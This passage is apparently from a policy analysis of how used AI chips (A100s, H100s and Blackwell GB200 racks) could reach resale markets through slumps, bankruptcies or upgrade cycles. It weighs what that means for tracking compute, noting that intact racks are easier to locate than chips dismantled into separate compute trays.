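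Kshirsagar, whose concern is the value of old chips, expects them to find buyers at lower prices. Low prices don't reduce the safety concern, because they let more people buy the chips. He writes that used Teslas fell in price until they reached people who couldn't afford a new one. The same has already happened with the 16 GB V100 module, which at $60 attracts hobbyists and university groups that would never have bought one for $10,000. A weak market would reduce the number of chips on sale only if prices fell below the cost of removing, testing and shipping them, at which point owners would scrap them.

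### What could bring more chips to market

A fall in AI spending could push rents below running costs. Rents would have to drop about 70% from $1.30 an hour for an A100 or $2.35 for an H100. H100 rents fell by more than that between summer 2023 and October 2025, so another such fall is possible.

But operators in a slump would also buy fewer new chips. Unless new machines need the space and power, an operator has no reason to remove an old chip that still covers its running costs. A mild slump might therefore delay retirements, while a severe one would force operators to retire many chips at once.

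Bankruptcies would have a faster effect. SemiAnalysis puts a typical large contract between a neocloud and an AI company at 50 megawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including the equipment around it, a site of that size holds about 36,000 H100s. Their combined computing power is 12 times that of the eBay listing and more than a third of the middle estimate for 2028. If no other cloud company took over the site, one failure could change the estimate more than several years of ordinary retirements would.

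Operators could also retire chips during a boom. At a site with no spare power, high rents can make replacing chips profitable, and in 2026 the main obstacle was a shortage of new ones. SemiAnalysis planned to watch how quickly new clusters of GB300s (a later Blackwell chip) opened, whether the shortages of processors and memory got worse, and how fast the AI companies' revenue grew. If supply caught up while demand and the power shortage continued, operators could start replacing A100s and H100s in large numbers. This seems more likely than a collapse to produce the high case, because owners would be replacing chips to earn more.

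Owners' expectations could speed up either change. In early 2026 neoclouds hurried to buy hardware before prices rose further, which pushed prices up again. Owners who expected resale prices to fall might likewise hurry to sell.

### Reselling whole racks

A buyer can put an eight-GPU server of A100s or H100s in an ordinary server room, but most Blackwell chips come in liquid-cooled racks. Epoch AI says that by far the most popular form of Blackwell is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Switches inside the rack connect all 72 GPUs so that they can work as one machine. Epoch AI cites estimates of $2.6 million to $3.5 million for a new rack.

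Few buyers could use such a rack. SemiAnalysis says 50 megawatts powers about 24,000 GPUs in the similar GB300 racks. That is 150 kilowatts per rack, as much as 125 average American homes use. The buyer also needs pipes for the coolant and a floor that can bear well over a tonne in one spot. Rajgopal points out that specialized equipment can be worth far less to a buyer than to its owner because nobody else needs it. Used racks will therefore go mostly to other data center operators, if they sell at all.

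Keeping racks whole is better for safety. An intact rack keeps 72 powerful chips together in a building with a large electricity supply, where investigators have a fair chance of finding them. Its seller will also have only a handful of possible buyers, and will probably learn a good deal about each before shipping a machine worth a million dollars or more.

Dealers might still take the racks apart. A GB200 rack holds 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs. One tray has about 720 GB of GPU memory, enough for a compressed copy of Kimi K2.6. The buyer would have to supply more than 5 kilowatts at the tray's input voltage and build a cooling loop. The four GPUs would also lose their fast connection to each other, because it runs through switches elsewhere in the rack. That would rule out some ways of running a model. Splitting the model by layers would probably still work over the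 tray's ordinary connections, because it needs far less bandwidth.

V100 modules once seemed almost as hard to reuse as GB200 trays, until small manufacturers began selling cheap adapters for them. Liquid cooling makes the trays a harder problem, but solving it would also be much more valuable. If thousands of trays go on sale in the early 2030s, someone will probably sell enclosures to run them in.

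Until then, most of the Blackwell chips that small buyers can use will come from the minority that Nvidia sold for eight-GPU servers. Some of these servers are air-cooled and fit in the same kind of room as an H100 server. Rack-scale designs also don't limit the resale of the A100s and H100s already sold, which make up more than 80% of the computing power in the middle case for 2030.
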